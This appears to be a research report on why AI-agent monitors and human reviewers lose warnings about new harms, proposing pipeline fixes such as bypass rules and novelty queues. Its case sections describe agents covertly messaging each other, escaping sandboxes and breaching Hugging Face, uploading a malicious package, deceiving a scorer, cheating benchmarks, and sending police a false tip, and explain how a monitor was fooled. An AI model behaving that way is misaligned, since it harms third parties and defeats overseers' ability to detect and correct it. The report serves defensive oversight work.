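Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each doctor ignores and suppresses similar ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that this has proved feasible only in single-site studies. Such software could have the same feedback problem as a security filter trained on analysts' past decisions.

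Security analysts, who may face thousands of alerts a day, describe similar pressures. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed analysts about the alarms their tools raise. According to Ndichu and colleagues' summary, analysts felt their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that tools should produce alarms analysts can interpret, to reduce burnout and allow a prompt response. An alarm about a new kind of attack is likely to be among the hardest to interpret, because no earlier case explains it. But interviews record what analysts believe about their work and cannot show how many attacks they missed.

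None of these studies of fatigue compared new kinds of warning with familiar ones.

### What a shorter queue does to attention

A filter that removes harmless items raises the share of real cases among those that people read. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how this might affect radiologists. They used mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 without, and the decisions radiologists had made about them in ordinary screening. Three other radiologists then read the same images as one list, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the output of a commercial AI system.

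| Setting | Women with cancer recalled for tests | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| List with 50% cancer, no AI | 81% | 33% |
| Same list, with AI output | 75% | 14% |

Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the list. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised it was common and became more willing to recall women. That would explain why they found more cancers than the original radiologists but also recalled many more healthy women. Part of the difference may have other causes, because the original radiologists were different people, had access to medical histories and were making decisions about real patients.

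If a filter had the same effect, it could miss some cases and reviewers could still find more overall. Suppose reviewers catch 61% of cases when they read everything and 81% when they read only what a filter selects. They would then find as many cases with the filter as without it if it passed on 61/81 of them, or about 75%. ModernBERT passed on nearly all path traversal attacks when it had been trained on that family, but only 55% when it had not. With these illustrative catch rates, reviewers using the filter would find about 81% of the familiar attacks and 45% of the new ones, compared with 61% of both if they read everything. Reviewers of AI agents cannot read everything, however.

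Even this calculation favors the filter, because it assumes that reviewers become equally alert to every kind of harm. If the hypothetical company's monitor put all 18 serious runs it caught into the 200 that staff read each day, 9% of the runs they read would be serious. But if 15 of those were familiar kinds and three were new, the new kinds would make up only 1.5% of the runs they read. The results from the illegal-items search suggest that reviewers would become more alert mainly to the familiar kinds.

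Filtering can also make real cases rarer in the queue. If software blocks known attacks automatically, the alerts left for people may be almost all harmless, and reviewers may come to expect that none of them are real.

### A low score can bury a warning twice

A warning with a low score can still reach a person. A colleague may report the run, or the filter may escalate it because most other runs score lower. If the reviewer sees the low score, it can affect their decision.

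Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured how a wrong "normal" label affects radiologists' decisions. Radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a further scan. They did this once without AI and three times with results that they believed came from AI programs. The researchers had chosen these results themselves and labelled four of the cancers "normal". Without a label, the radiologists missed these four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong label, they missed them between 21% and 33% of the time.

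The radiologists' miss rate varied with how the AI result was presented. It was highest, at 33%, when they believed the result would stay in the patient's file. It fell to 21% when the program also drew boxes around suspicious areas on the X-rays it called abnormal, perhaps because this left the radiologists more attention for the other X-rays. These figures come from only five radiologists and four X-rays, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

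A larger experiment found a strong effect at every level of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system, to 27 radiologists. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
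|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results cover wrong suggestions in general, so they don't isolate the effect of ratings that were too low.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested radiologists with a real AI system. After seeing its output, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. They also recalled far fewer healthy women. But they were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle or few. Their average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds per mammogram, which may mean they searched less carefully, although they had also seen the images before. A new kind of harm often shows few recognised signs, so reviewers may be especially likely to accept a low score for it.

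Reviewers do not always follow the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) reports 45 readings in which a second reader missed a cancer. In 13 of them, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed the flag. Reviewers may therefore also lose a warning by dismissing a correct high score. Experience can protect against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), false AI marks cut the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but did not change that share for very experienced readers.

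All these experiments used known diseases. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated how misleading confidence scores for security alerts might increase missed attacks. Their simulated analyst was a fixed rule that closed any alert scoring below 0.7, so the results are not evidence of how real analysts behave.

The cache notes show why trusting the score is a mistake when the harm is new. The filter fitted to two signs (unneeded credentials and a disabled log) gave the run containing them a 0.67% probability of harm. Suppose a reviewer reads the notes and judges that such text is 20 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one. If the reviewer has not seen the score and expects 9% of the queue to be serious, Bayes' rule puts the probability of harm at about 66%. A reviewer who starts from the filter's 0.67% arrives at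 about 12% and may close the run.

The score reflects only the absence of those signs, which the reviewer can already see in the transcript. It contains no information about the notes, but a reviewer who treats it as a second opinion on the whole run will count it as evidence that the notes are harmless.

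## Case reports: warnings that AI laboratories recorded but did not act on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the seven weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had three times noticed parts of the activity behind it. The company and outside researchers have since published enough detail to match most of the warnings to the decisions that followed.

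### Agents that left each other notes

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. But they could all reach one shared service, Artifactory, which stores software packages for agents to install. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on May 12 an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding such notes and writing their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

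This is close to the invented case of notes in a shared cache. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to fetch packages, which also let them write messages. Creating the message board therefore required no break-in that a security tool could detect. It became dangerous because of what the agents shared on it, including ways to reach the internet.

The transcripts contained signs of a growing problem. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack. During that run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A team that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise.

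### Seven weeks of warnings

The table is based on the technical report and a shorter account that OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The last column is an interpretation of those accounts.

| Date | Warning | Response | What let the warning drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described | Probably a category that did not fit, and a failed handover |
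| June 27 | A security tool flagged a port sweep (a search for open entry points), which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | A human judgement |
| July 5 | An outage alert led responders to find that agents had taken control of Artifactory | Staff repaired and rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on July 7 | A failed handover, and probably a category that did not fit |
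| July 8–13 | No alert, although agents rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face | None | Missing monitoring |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access roles | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | The warning was not dropped |

OpenAI's accounts do not explain how the team came across the message board in late May, or whom it told. In early August, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported on a talk by OpenAI executives and dated the company's discovery of the messages to early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI's report dated the first observation to late May, more than a month earlier.

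The company partly explains the poor response. It writes that agents' behaviour can take new forms that do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. It does not link this to a date, but the explanation fits late May well. Agents writing notes to each other with a login they were allowed to use would not look like a security breach, and nobody outside the company had yet reported any harm.

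On June 27, the warning got much further. The tool detected the activity, the alert reached people, and they found the message board. In the earlier formula, *c* × *r* × *q* × *d*, the warning passed the first three steps and failed at *d*, the step at which a reader recognises a serious event and gets someone to act. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the decision. The responders may have thought a port sweep was part of the exercise, because the test, ExploitGym, asks agents to find and exploit flaws in software. They may also not have known that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. According to OpenAI's account, responders found the evidence only on July 5.

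The response on July 5 was competent but incomplete. Staff took Artifactory offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect. The repairs addressed how the agents had got in but not why they were writing to each other. By the end of July 8, agents had reached the internet again and rebuilt the board, this time with their messages written in folder names.

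OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or the importance of the agents' communication. One team had seen an agent using the board in May, and on-call responders had identified it a week before the outage, but the company did not get this information to the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

Another warning came from outside OpenAI when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, after the July 19 alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

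No public account attributes any of these steps to a learned filter that scored the activity too low. The monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the July tests. In May, OpenAI was already monitoring many of its large training runs, but it did not specify in its accounts whether these included the runs in which the messages began. If those runs were monitored, a monitor may have read the first messages and scored them as harmless.

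A port sweep, an outage and unusual use of access roles triggered the three alerts. Security teams were watching for all of these long before AI agents existed, and none of the alerts was about agents communicating. The Illinois supercomputing centre similarly detected a previously unknown exploit because the attacker went on to scan the network. Familiar signs can thus help people notice a new kind of harm, but they can also lead people to a familiar explanation. OpenAI, for example, responded to the outage by repairing the software.

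### Whether OpenAI's present monitor would have caught it

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Such a page would have alerted the security team about nine days before the alert of July 19, because agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. But it would have come about two weeks after the alert of June 27 and more than six weeks after the internal team's observation in May. A further warning would have stopped the tests only if the people who received it had acted on it, so OpenAI has also introduced rules on when people who receive a warning must pause a run.

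The claim also rests on a monitor that OpenAI improved while investigating the incident, when it worked specifically on recall for the types of behaviour involved. Testing the improved monitor on the same incident is like testing a web filter on path traversal attacks after training it on them. ModernBERT appeared far better at detecting those attacks when they were included in its training than when they were withheld.

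OpenAI both extended monitoring to these tests and made the monitor better at recognising this behaviour, and the claim does not separate the two changes. Extending monitoring alone might have been enough. OpenAI could find out by running its early July version of the monitor on the same transcripts, but it does not report such a test in its accounts.

The number of agents involved makes the claim easier to believe. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July activity on OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor recognised the problem in only 5% of such runs. If its mistakes were independent, the chance that it would flag at least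 one of 50 runs would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A monitor tends to repeat its mistakes on similar transcripts, so the true chance would be lower. Even so, a monitor with poor recall could have caught this incident while missing most cases in which an agent acts alone.

A high catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, and OpenAI gives none for the replay. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, all instructed to exploit software. OpenAI reports that its customer safeguards would have flagged ExploitGym responses as unsafe. But those safeguards detect dangerous hacking, which the test requires, so they would probably have flagged many honest runs too.

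OpenAI's auto-review system, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, provides somewhat better evidence. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Hindsight is less of a concern because OpenAI already offered the system to customers and did not build it in response to this incident. However, OpenAI again does not report how often the system flags actions in honest runs.

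Accounts differ on how far monitors can trust the transcripts. Agents tried to disguise their actions to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found some successfully disguised actions, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning may be less vulnerable to this, since the agents openly discussed their plans to deceive the scorer.

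In the published investigations, no outside group has confirmed the paging claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity and argues that the signs were not well hidden. It bases this judgement on the published facts and does not test the monitor.

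The claim is plausible for a repeat of the same event, because so many agents took part and wrote so openly about what they were doing. It is much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of behaviour.

### A replay in which the monitor failed

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents and got a less reassuring result. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read transcripts afterwards and look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors missed the incident that concerned the company most.

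In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public online library where Python programmers get most of the packages they install. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

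This is the clearest published case at an AI laboratory of a learned filter dismissing a serious event, but it happened in a replay, so it did not keep a warning from any real reviewer. The monitor does not seem to have failed because the behaviour was new. Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as a new kind of misalignment, and it had designed the monitor to look for recklessness. The monitor failed because it accepted the agent's mistaken or biased account of the situation. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often described their own cheating plainly.

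Defences that act during a run did better in Anthropic's tests. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours reliably. A type of classifier already used in products to block dangerous autonomous actions would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Like OpenAI's replay, these tests used events the company already knew about.

A recorded warning can also go unread for months. Anthropic identified the first three incidents after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on July 30. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had taken place in January, about seven months earlier.

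Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed only those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence about unauthorised internet access, but Claude would not have seen a new kind of harm that left no such signs.

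### A false tip to the police

Cases from the same summer show how a new kind of action can fall outside a list of prohibited ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) groups them into four categories: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and reports minimal real-world impact.

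On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a page about the case. Its tip said it had seen someone who matched the description of the killer, although the website contained no such description.

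According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked the run against the same list could have concluded that Claude had followed its instructions. A monitor given a broader question, such as whether the action could mislead a real person, would have been more likely to catch the false tip.

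The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). That would put the notification in about the second half of September. The dates suggest that Anthropic found the case during its August and September search of old transcripts, rather than through an alert on the day. They do not show whether a monitor read the run in July and scored it low or never read it, or how much of the delay came before Anthropic found the case.

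Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This suggests that the company did not yet trust its monitoring.

On the police side, the tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. That was the right outcome for the homicide inquiry, because the tip contained no real information. But the tip was also a sign that an AI system was sending false statements to a police force, and marking it as spam hid that warning.

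### What the cases leave out

Organisations failed to act on alerts long before they had AI agents to oversee. In 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. Target's security software had flagged the attackers' malware before most of the theft took place. The company later explained that its team had reviewed the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. As at OpenAI on June 27, the detector worked, but people made the wrong decision about what it had found.

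Such accounts make the decision look careless because readers already know the outcome. To judge it fairly, they would also need to know how often staff had been right to close similar alerts, and the published account of the OpenAI incident does not include that figure. Suppose the on-call staff at OpenAI had closed 500 alerts about security tests over the previous year, and only the one on June 27 mattered. They would have been right 99.8% of the time, and a rule to stop the test after every alert would have caused 499 needless interruptions. If they had closed only five, they would have been right 80% of the time, and the same rule would have caused four needless interruptions.

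OpenAI's accounts do not give the number of similar alerts. It could be large, since very few of the alerts at the Illinois centre were linked to a successful attack.

Case reports also over-represent failures that leave a record. When a person dismisses an alert, the alert, the time and often the decision remain on record, and investigators can find them after something goes wrong. When a monitor gives a transcript a very low score, no one receives an alert or makes a decision, so there may be nothing to investigate unless the harm comes to light in another way. So although human mistakes are prominent in these cases, this is weak evidence that people lose more warnings than filters do. In Canale's simulation, most of the new attacks never raised an alert, so a history based on the simulated company's alerts would have left them out.

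## Changes to the pipeline that keep new warnings visible

Improving a monitor after an incident mainly helps with events of the same kind. A team can keep other new kinds of event visible by changing the pipeline around the monitor so that a low score alone does not close a run. Several such changes look promising, but most of the evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks in which harm is far more common than in a real review queue.

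### Rules based on consequences

A *bypass rule* sends certain items to people regardless of the model's score. Teams can base these rules on what an action does, such as gaining access to credentials or crossing a security boundary, because a harm unlike any past case may still have a consequence that people know to be serious. The European list of designated medical events is based on the same idea.

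*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple version of such a rule. The agent stops and asks a person if

estimated chance of success < threshold, **or** the action is irreversible, **or** its cost exceeds a limit.

The "or" protects a new kind of warning. If irreversibility were one more sign in a weighted sum, harmless-looking signs could outweigh it. The retrained filter gave the run with the cache notes log-odds of −7, so a sign with a weight of 2 would raise its probability of harm only to 0.67%, below a 1% threshold for review.

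To write these rules, a team has to define what counts as a serious consequence. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by three properties: whether anyone can undo the action, whether its effect reaches other people or shared systems, and whether it gives someone lasting access or new powers. The top grade goes to whole runs in which the agent completes two or more consequential actions of increasing severity, such as copying data out and then deleting it. A program assigns the grades from structured records of each action.

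A rule-based program can flag an action without relying on the agent's account of it. Anthropic's monitor missed the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI because the monitor relied on the model's statement that it was in a simulation. A rule that flagged every upload to a public software repository for human review would have caught that run, provided it used network records.

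The amount of extra review depends on how often the consequence occurs in ordinary work. Writing to a shared cache affects a shared system, so a rule about shared systems would cover the cache notes. But if 5% of the hypothetical company's million daily runs write to a cache, the rule would send 50,000 runs to staff who can read 200. A narrower rule could cover only text that one agent writes and an unrelated agent later follows, but somebody would have to think of that rule first. Decoys avoid most of this extra review. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems. For example, a false credential that no legitimate task requires should cause few false alarms, though it catches only agents that find it and try to use it.

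There is little direct evidence on how well bypass rules work for new kinds of harm. In Canale's simulation, a policy of this sort kept the language model from handling most detected attacks, but it relied on risk ratings tuned on familiar attacks. At Sandia National Laboratories, Kavaler and colleagues tested a fixed exception to the method in which analysts label every second alert and software labels the rest. Analysts also had to inspect every alert that arrived alone instead of in a group, regardless of its potential consequences. The share of important alerts caught rose from 97.2% to 98.4%, and the saving in work fell from 50% to 48.4%. The exception required about 9,800 more inspections to catch 374 more important alerts, or about 26 inspections for each one.

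### A separate queue for unusual activity

When a queue ranks runs by how closely they resemble known harms, reviewers will rarely see a run that resembles none of them. A team can keep a second queue, ranked by a *novelty score*, and reserve some daily reviews for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that automated policy can handle agents' requests to take low-risk, reversible actions, but that novel actions still need a person's approval.

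An *isolation forest* is a common way to calculate a novelty score. Das, Wong and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of runs, each described by numbers such as its count of cache writes.
2. Pick one of these numbers at random, and a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Split the sample at the cut-off, then split each part in the same way until every run is alone.
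4. Repeat with new samples to build many such trees, often 100.
5. Average the number of splits it takes to isolate each run. The fewer the splits, the more unusual the run.

Suppose seven runs wrote between 0 and 5 notes to the cache and an eighth wrote 50. A random cut-off between 0 and 50 has a 90% chance of falling above 5, which would separate the eighth run from the others in one step. If the eighth run had instead written three notes containing dangerous instructions, this count would not have set it apart.

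The main objection to novelty queues is that most unusual activity is harmless, and the evidence supports this. In Canale's simulated company of 200 people, an isolation forest found 36% of attacks but raised 270 false alarms a day. Limited to ten false alarms a day, it found 3%. On real login records from Los Alamos, signals for first-time combinations of user and machine fired 32,000 times a day. Unusual activity is also easy to fake. When Kisielewicz and colleagues padded harmless web requests with about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters, their anomaly detector escalated all of them, so an attacker could fill a novelty queue with junk.

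A raw list of unusual events is therefore close to useless for a small team. Combining signals helps. Canale's pipeline found 49% of attacks within the same limit of ten false alarms a day when it added up evidence about each person, device or service and gave less weight to rules that fired often. But reducing the weight of those rules also hid new malicious programs when staff installed a lot of new software.

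### Letting reviewers' answers re-rank the queue

*Active anomaly discovery* uses reviewers' answers to push harmless oddities down the list. In the version that Das and colleagues built on the isolation forest, every branching point and end point in the trees has a weight, and a run's score is the sum of the weights along its paths. All the weights start out equal, so the first ranking is the same as the standard isolation forest's. A reviewer examines the top run and marks it as a true anomaly or harmless. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that confirmed anomalies score above a cut-off, set at the top 3% of runs, and dismissed runs score below it. It counts errors on confirmed anomalies 100 times as heavily as errors on dismissed runs, and a further penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. The reviewer then examines the new top run.

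In tests on eight public datasets with a simulated reviewer, this method never found fewer anomalies than the plain isolation forest and sometimes found twice as many. *Effectiveness of Tree-based Ensembles for Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2019) reports gains of up to 250% on one dataset.

But anomalies made up between 0.9% and 7% of the items in these datasets. At the hypothetical company, only 5 runs in a million are serious and of a new kind, which is at least 1,800 times rarer. Its reviewers might mark runs "harmless" for weeks before they confirmed anything, so the algorithm would mostly learn which runs to rank lower. The simulated reviewer was also always right, whereas a real one may fail to recognise a new kind of harm and so cause similar runs to be ranked lower.

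Feedback can also bring back the preference for familiar harm that the second queue was meant to avoid. When Das, Wong and colleagues plotted which items their algorithm selected, they saw it move towards regions where the reviewer had confirmed anomalies and away from regions where the reviewer had dismissed items. A method in the 2019 study partly remedies this by showing the reviewer three varied items from the ten highest-ranked, instead of the top three. This covered more classes of item on most datasets and, in the examples shown, found about as many anomalies.

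Whether an anomaly is useful depends on the reviewer. *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024) applies the method to astronomy, where image artefacts can waste an expert's time. The study found that the number of artefacts flagged depended on which features the algorithm focused on. For AI agents, crashed tools and malformed logs could waste reviewers' time in the same way.

### Comparing groups of agents

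*Hodoscope* compares groups of runs, which avoids some of the noise in a search for anything rare. For each action on its map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review. It then favours actions that have a large difference and lie far from those the reviewer has already seen, so the reviewer does not keep seeing the same pattern.

In a comparison of models on the coding benchmark Commit0, this exposed a flaw that nobody had reported. The benchmark asks agents to rewrite deleted code, but the original was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. A monitor might not have caught the copying, since Claude Opus 4.6 judged a similar action from another benchmark to be routine until the researchers told it about the exploit.

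The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first clear case of cheating.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hodoscope* | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Spread out across the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Choosing actions only for their distance from one another worked less well than choosing at random, so a good novelty queue needs more than variety. The random row also shows how common the cheating was, at 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench. On two of the three benchmarks, people already knew about the exploit. A harm that appears in a single run may not form a visible cluster. If a team has earlier runs for comparison, the method suits behaviour that spreads, such as the use of a message board by about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents.

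Reviewers can also pick out odd runs by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading runs that ended in tool errors and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, in which the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

### A third outcome for unfamiliar items

Most filters must label each item harmful or harmless. *Abstention* adds a third label, "unlike anything known", and sends items with that label to a person. Deciding when a filter should abstain is hard, because the filter can give a new kind of harm the wrong label with high confidence.

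One option is to train several models and compare their answers. The models should agree when the training examples determine the answer but may extrapolate differently when they don't, so disagreement can be a sign of novelty. Averaging the models also reduces the effect of one unlucky training run. When Kisielewicz and colleagues averaged their ModernBERT runs, the combined filter escalated 98% of withheld Log4Shell attacks, compared with 60% to 96% for single runs.

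Adding the models' disagreement to this average as a second signal raised the escalation rate for withheld path traversal attacks only from 75% to 77%, because the models often agreed on the wrong answer.

Escalating requests when a zero-shot model gave inconsistent answers to four wordings of the question did not help either. Every model except Laya tended to answer more consistently about withheld attacks than about harmless requests, so this method used up the budget on harmless requests. For these models, a random withheld attack had a wider spread of answers than a random harmless request only 23% to 44% of the time. Pairing two different models did not help significantly for any of the seven attack families.

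The novelty score slightly improved ModernBERT's results on traversal, but it lowered the share escalated for Log4Shell from 96% to 92%. This drop occurred because the two signals had to split the same 5% budget.

Abstention worked best when an attack's score fell between the conformal rule's two thresholds. With ModernBERT's scores, the rule escalated 57% of withheld cross-site scripting attacks this way and closed only 5%, while less than 1% of harmless traffic needed attention. It still closed most withheld traversal attacks, which scored like harmless requests. Abstention therefore adds little review work when familiar harmful and harmless items score far apart, but it does not replace a signal that works without past cases.

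### Keeping closed items open to correction

When a filter closes an item that nobody has read, the team can store it as unlabelled instead of harmless. To do this, each record needs to show whether a person examined the item. At Sandia, for example, software would have copied half the labels from earlier alerts. If the records did not distinguish them from an analyst's own labels, a later filter would learn from both as if people had checked them all.

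Once someone recognises a new kind of harm, the team can search its old records for more cases and correct their labels, which also repairs the training data. In the earlier example, the team had stored 90 of 100 harmful events as harmless. If a new search finds 80 of those 90 and the team relabels them, the harm rate learned in retraining rises from 10% to 90%.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed old reasoning records and found that agents had, in rare cases, learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. Some agents first wrote notes to shared systems as a kind of memory or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI would have missed this if it had searched only the records from the July tests.

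The result of a search depends on which records it covers. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for its first search, and so missed a set that staff came across in August. A list of records drawn up without a model's help would have been a useful check. Records must also be kept long enough to be searched. The Illinois supercomputing centre, for example, deletes its raw connection logs after two years.

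Teams will also want their monitor to recognise the new kind in future, but adding examples to its instructions can make it catch less. *Hodoscope* reports a test in which four monitors received six examples of cheating found with the paper's tool. At a 5% false alarm rate, the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, while the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the four, fell from 86% to 58%. The paper suggests that the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on specific tricks. A team should test the new instructions on old kinds of harm before using them.

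### Pausing when nobody can rule out harm

A new kind of warning is often hard to confirm, so the outcome may depend on what happens while people are unsure. On June 27, OpenAI continued the test by default.

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 reverses that default for the most serious flags. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page security and research staff at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers the page. Under these targets, staff would pause the activity about an hour after detection, whereas on July 19 they took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests.

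The 30-minute rule helps keep new kinds of warning visible because staff are least likely to explain those away in half an hour. It might have changed the outcome on June 27, when responders had already established that agents were sweeping ports and using a message board. But the rule applies to monitors that read agents' reasoning, and that alert came from a security tool. OpenAI was still developing the wider framework that would cover security signals.

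The drawback is needless pauses. In the earlier hypothetical, stopping after each of 500 alerts caused 499 needless pauses. If staff could show within 30 minutes that 480 of those alerts were false alarms, the new default would cause 19. There would be pressure to keep that number down by raising the threshold for paging staff, and the monitor would then page nobody about a new kind of behaviour that it scored low. OpenAI has published no figures on how the rule works in practice.

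A full review queue can also trigger action by default. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats a lack of reviewers as itself a reason to escalate, because a signal that nobody reviews is unmonitored. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that operators slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the load exceeds a set limit. Under this rule, if 260 runs qualified for 200 review places, the operator would have to act instead of leaving the last 60 unread.

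### Reports that fit no category

People who notice something odd need somewhere to report it. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) assign each failed run one of 16 types of failure, add a free-text note and flag ambiguous cases for a second review. The note preserves details that the categories leave out. But since every failure must have a main category, a new kind could still be filed under the closest existing one. An explicit "none of these" option avoids that. Zheng and colleagues found a new class of exploit by reading such unclassified notes.

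Free text is useful only if somebody reads it and can act on it. If the people who saw the message board in May and in June had reported it to the same person at OpenAI, the company would have had a better chance of connecting the two sightings. OpenAI's plan now calls for specifying which teams must join the response to a misalignment incident and who may decide to pause or restart activity. It does not describe a way to report, in free text, observations that nobody has yet classed as an incident.

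The owner also needs a rule for when a report is finished. *R-BED* requires a failure or near miss to pass through six stages: discover, reproduce, contain, fix, verify and learn. For high-consequence cases, the people who verify a fix cannot be the ones who made it, and the last stage requires at least one change to how the organisation evaluates the system. OpenAI's July 5 repairs would probably not have met this standard, because they restored the service without changing how anyone watched for communication between agents.

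### Dividing 200 daily reviews

The hypothetical company has a million runs a day, 15 serious runs of known kinds and five of new kinds, and its staff can read 200. Suppose that:

- the main queue puts 12 of the known runs in its top 100, one more in the next 50 and one more in the 50 after that, but none of the new ones in its top 200
- a novelty detector marks 2,000 harmless runs as unusual, along with three of the five new ones, while the other two look routine
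- software sorts these unusual runs into 400 groups of similar runs, each of the three new ones has a group to itself, and reviewers read one run from each of as many groups as they have places for, chosen at random.

The five new runs are all of different kinds, and each kind recurs once a day. This example leaves out the separate places that bypass rules would need.

| Main queue / novelty queue / chance | Known kinds read per day | New kinds read per day | New kinds read per day without grouping |
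|---|---|---|---|
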